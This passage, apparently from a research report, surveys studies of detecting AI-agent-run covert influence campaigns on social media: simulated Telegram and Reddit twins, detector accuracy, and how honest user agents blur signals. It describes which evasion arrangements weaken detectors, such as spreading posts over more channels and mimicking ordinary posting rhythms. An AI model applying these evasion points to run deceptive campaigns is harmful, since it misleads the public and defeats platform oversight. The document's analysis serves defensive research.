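The signal can still become too faint to use if an operator spreads the posts across more channels. Forty campaign posts a day can come from ten channels posting four each or forty channels posting one each, and TeleTwin's detectors would work poorly on the second arrangement. But that arrangement requires four times as many accounts, each of which costs money and may leave a technical indicator. Shared targets also can't distinguish a campaign from sincere supporters of the same cause.

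Qiao and colleagues got their best results from methods that examined who interacted with whom. One reached 90% accuracy, compared with 71% to 78% for methods that used account statistics. Part of that success came from a flaw in the simulation. The human accounts came from old Reddit data, so they never replied to bots, though bots could reply to them. When the team reversed some of the interactions to imitate human replies, accuracy initially fell.

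None of these studies tests infrastructure. IO Factory's "infrastructure" phase only sets up accounts and connections on the simulated platform, without phones, network addresses or payment cards. A real platform can see these, so a campaign that evades all five TeleTwin detectors might still be easy for Meta to trace. The experiments also provide no evidence that technical indicators will keep working against agents, and one can say only that better writing does not hide a shared device.

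Account history has been useful for detecting human operators. Schneider and colleagues found that the IRA's Reddit accounts alternated between bursts of activity and long silences. They posted again within a minute 25% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary users, and were more than three times as likely to go quiet for over 72 hours. When the researchers replaced 40% of the recorded actions with random ones, their detector's F1 score fell only from 94.4% to 90.9%.

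Random noise is a much easier test than an agent that deliberately imitates ordinary users, though. Even among the human trolls, 18 of the 99 behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest. BotSim's designers gave their bots realistic posting rates and ratios of posts to comments, which probably explains why account statistics worked less well there than on most older datasets. They did not test the sequence of choices that Schneider and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether that signal would still work against such bots.

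TeleTwin's campaign channels had only two weeks of history. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that future detectors should use longer histories and examine who influenced whom. An agent can't make an account age faster, so an operator who wants an older account still has to wait or buy one.

### When ordinary users have agents too

Automation used to be a reason to look more closely at an account, but that is changing as companies sell agents that act on their users' behalf. In October 2026, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that OpenAI had opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make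 purchases through accounts the user connects.

Most people may never let an agent post in public, but even a minority doing so would make automation a weak sign of a covert campaign. Suppose a campaign uses agents to run 10,000 accounts on a platform where a million honest users let agents post for them. A detector that recognised automation perfectly would flag 1,010,000 accounts, and only about 1% would belong to the campaign.

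Many of those users would have good reasons. Schroeder and colleagues point out that an openly disclosed agent could help people take part in politics if they lack time or don't speak the main language well. A farmer near the dam might ask an agent to translate his objections and post them every week. The platform would need to know whether the account belongs to a real person who has agreed to what it publishes, and it couldn't tell that from the posts alone.

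Honest agents could also make the meaning of posts a less useful signal. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found this problem when they repeated their test in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the Telegram channels. One language model played 100 channels, guided by each channel's past posts, and reacted to real messages from 20 official and state media channels.

The twin's daily volume of posts about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran correlated with the real volume at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. But when war broke out between Iran and Israel in June 2025, real coverage rose more than tenfold on the first day, while the twin's only doubled.

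Every detector failed inside the twin. The one that compares the meaning of posts had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC in the twin was about 0.6. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant flagging more than half of the innocent ones.

One reason was that the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted the signal. The larger reason was that the innocent channels sounded so alike. Even with no campaign present, the detector scored a typical innocent channel about 40 times higher for coordination in the twin than in real life.

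The twin also showed that persuasion can cause false positives. When campaign channels appeared in the feeds of innocent channels, some of the innocent channels restated the rumours in their own words, and the detector then flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could become more like their twin as people write more posts with AI. The twin is an extreme case, because a single model wrote for nearly everyone and the channels had no memory beyond a six-hour feed. Real users would choose among several models and bring their own opinions. Still, if thousands of the dam's real opponents asked the same assistant for a short post about flooding, their posts could look more like a coordinated campaign than if they had written them themselves.

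### Audiences, budgets and mistakes

Simulated audiences seem to be far easier to influence than real ones. In the study by Orlando and colleagues, more than 80% of the sympathetic ordinary agents adopted the campaign's hashtag after exposure to ten or fewer campaign posts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between real users' exposure to IRA posts and changes in their opinions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because adopting a hashtag is a smaller step than changing one's mind. But a language model playing a social media user may also be unusually likely to join in.

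Real audiences also get news offline. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites an Afrobarometer survey in which radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries in 2024–2025. An online campaign might therefore reach most people only if a broadcaster or a neighbour repeats it. None of the four simulations includes a radio station, although a real station gave a Russian operation in the Central African Republic much of its reach.

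Unlike simulated operators, real ones have to buy accounts and replace them after a takedown. They also have to keep the accounts from being linked to each other, explain the results to a client and decide whether a quiet campaign is worth paying for. The cost of running the agents is probably a minor obstacle compared with buying and replacing accounts. Simulating TeleTwin's 100 channels for three months took roughly 29 hours on one high-end AI processor, although the campaign channels' ordinary posts would add to that.

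Agents also make mistakes. In TeleTwin, small changes to the instructions moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, compared with a real rate of about 10%. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then had separate software set the rate instead. In some campaigns, the model also failed to reword 3% to 6% of the posts, leaving exact copies across channels.

The accounts in the botnet that Yang and Menczer studied made the more obvious mistake of revealing in their tweets that they were bots, according to Qiao and colleagues. Investigators have often caught human operators through similar errors, and an unsupervised agent could repeat one across hundreds of accounts before its operator noticed.
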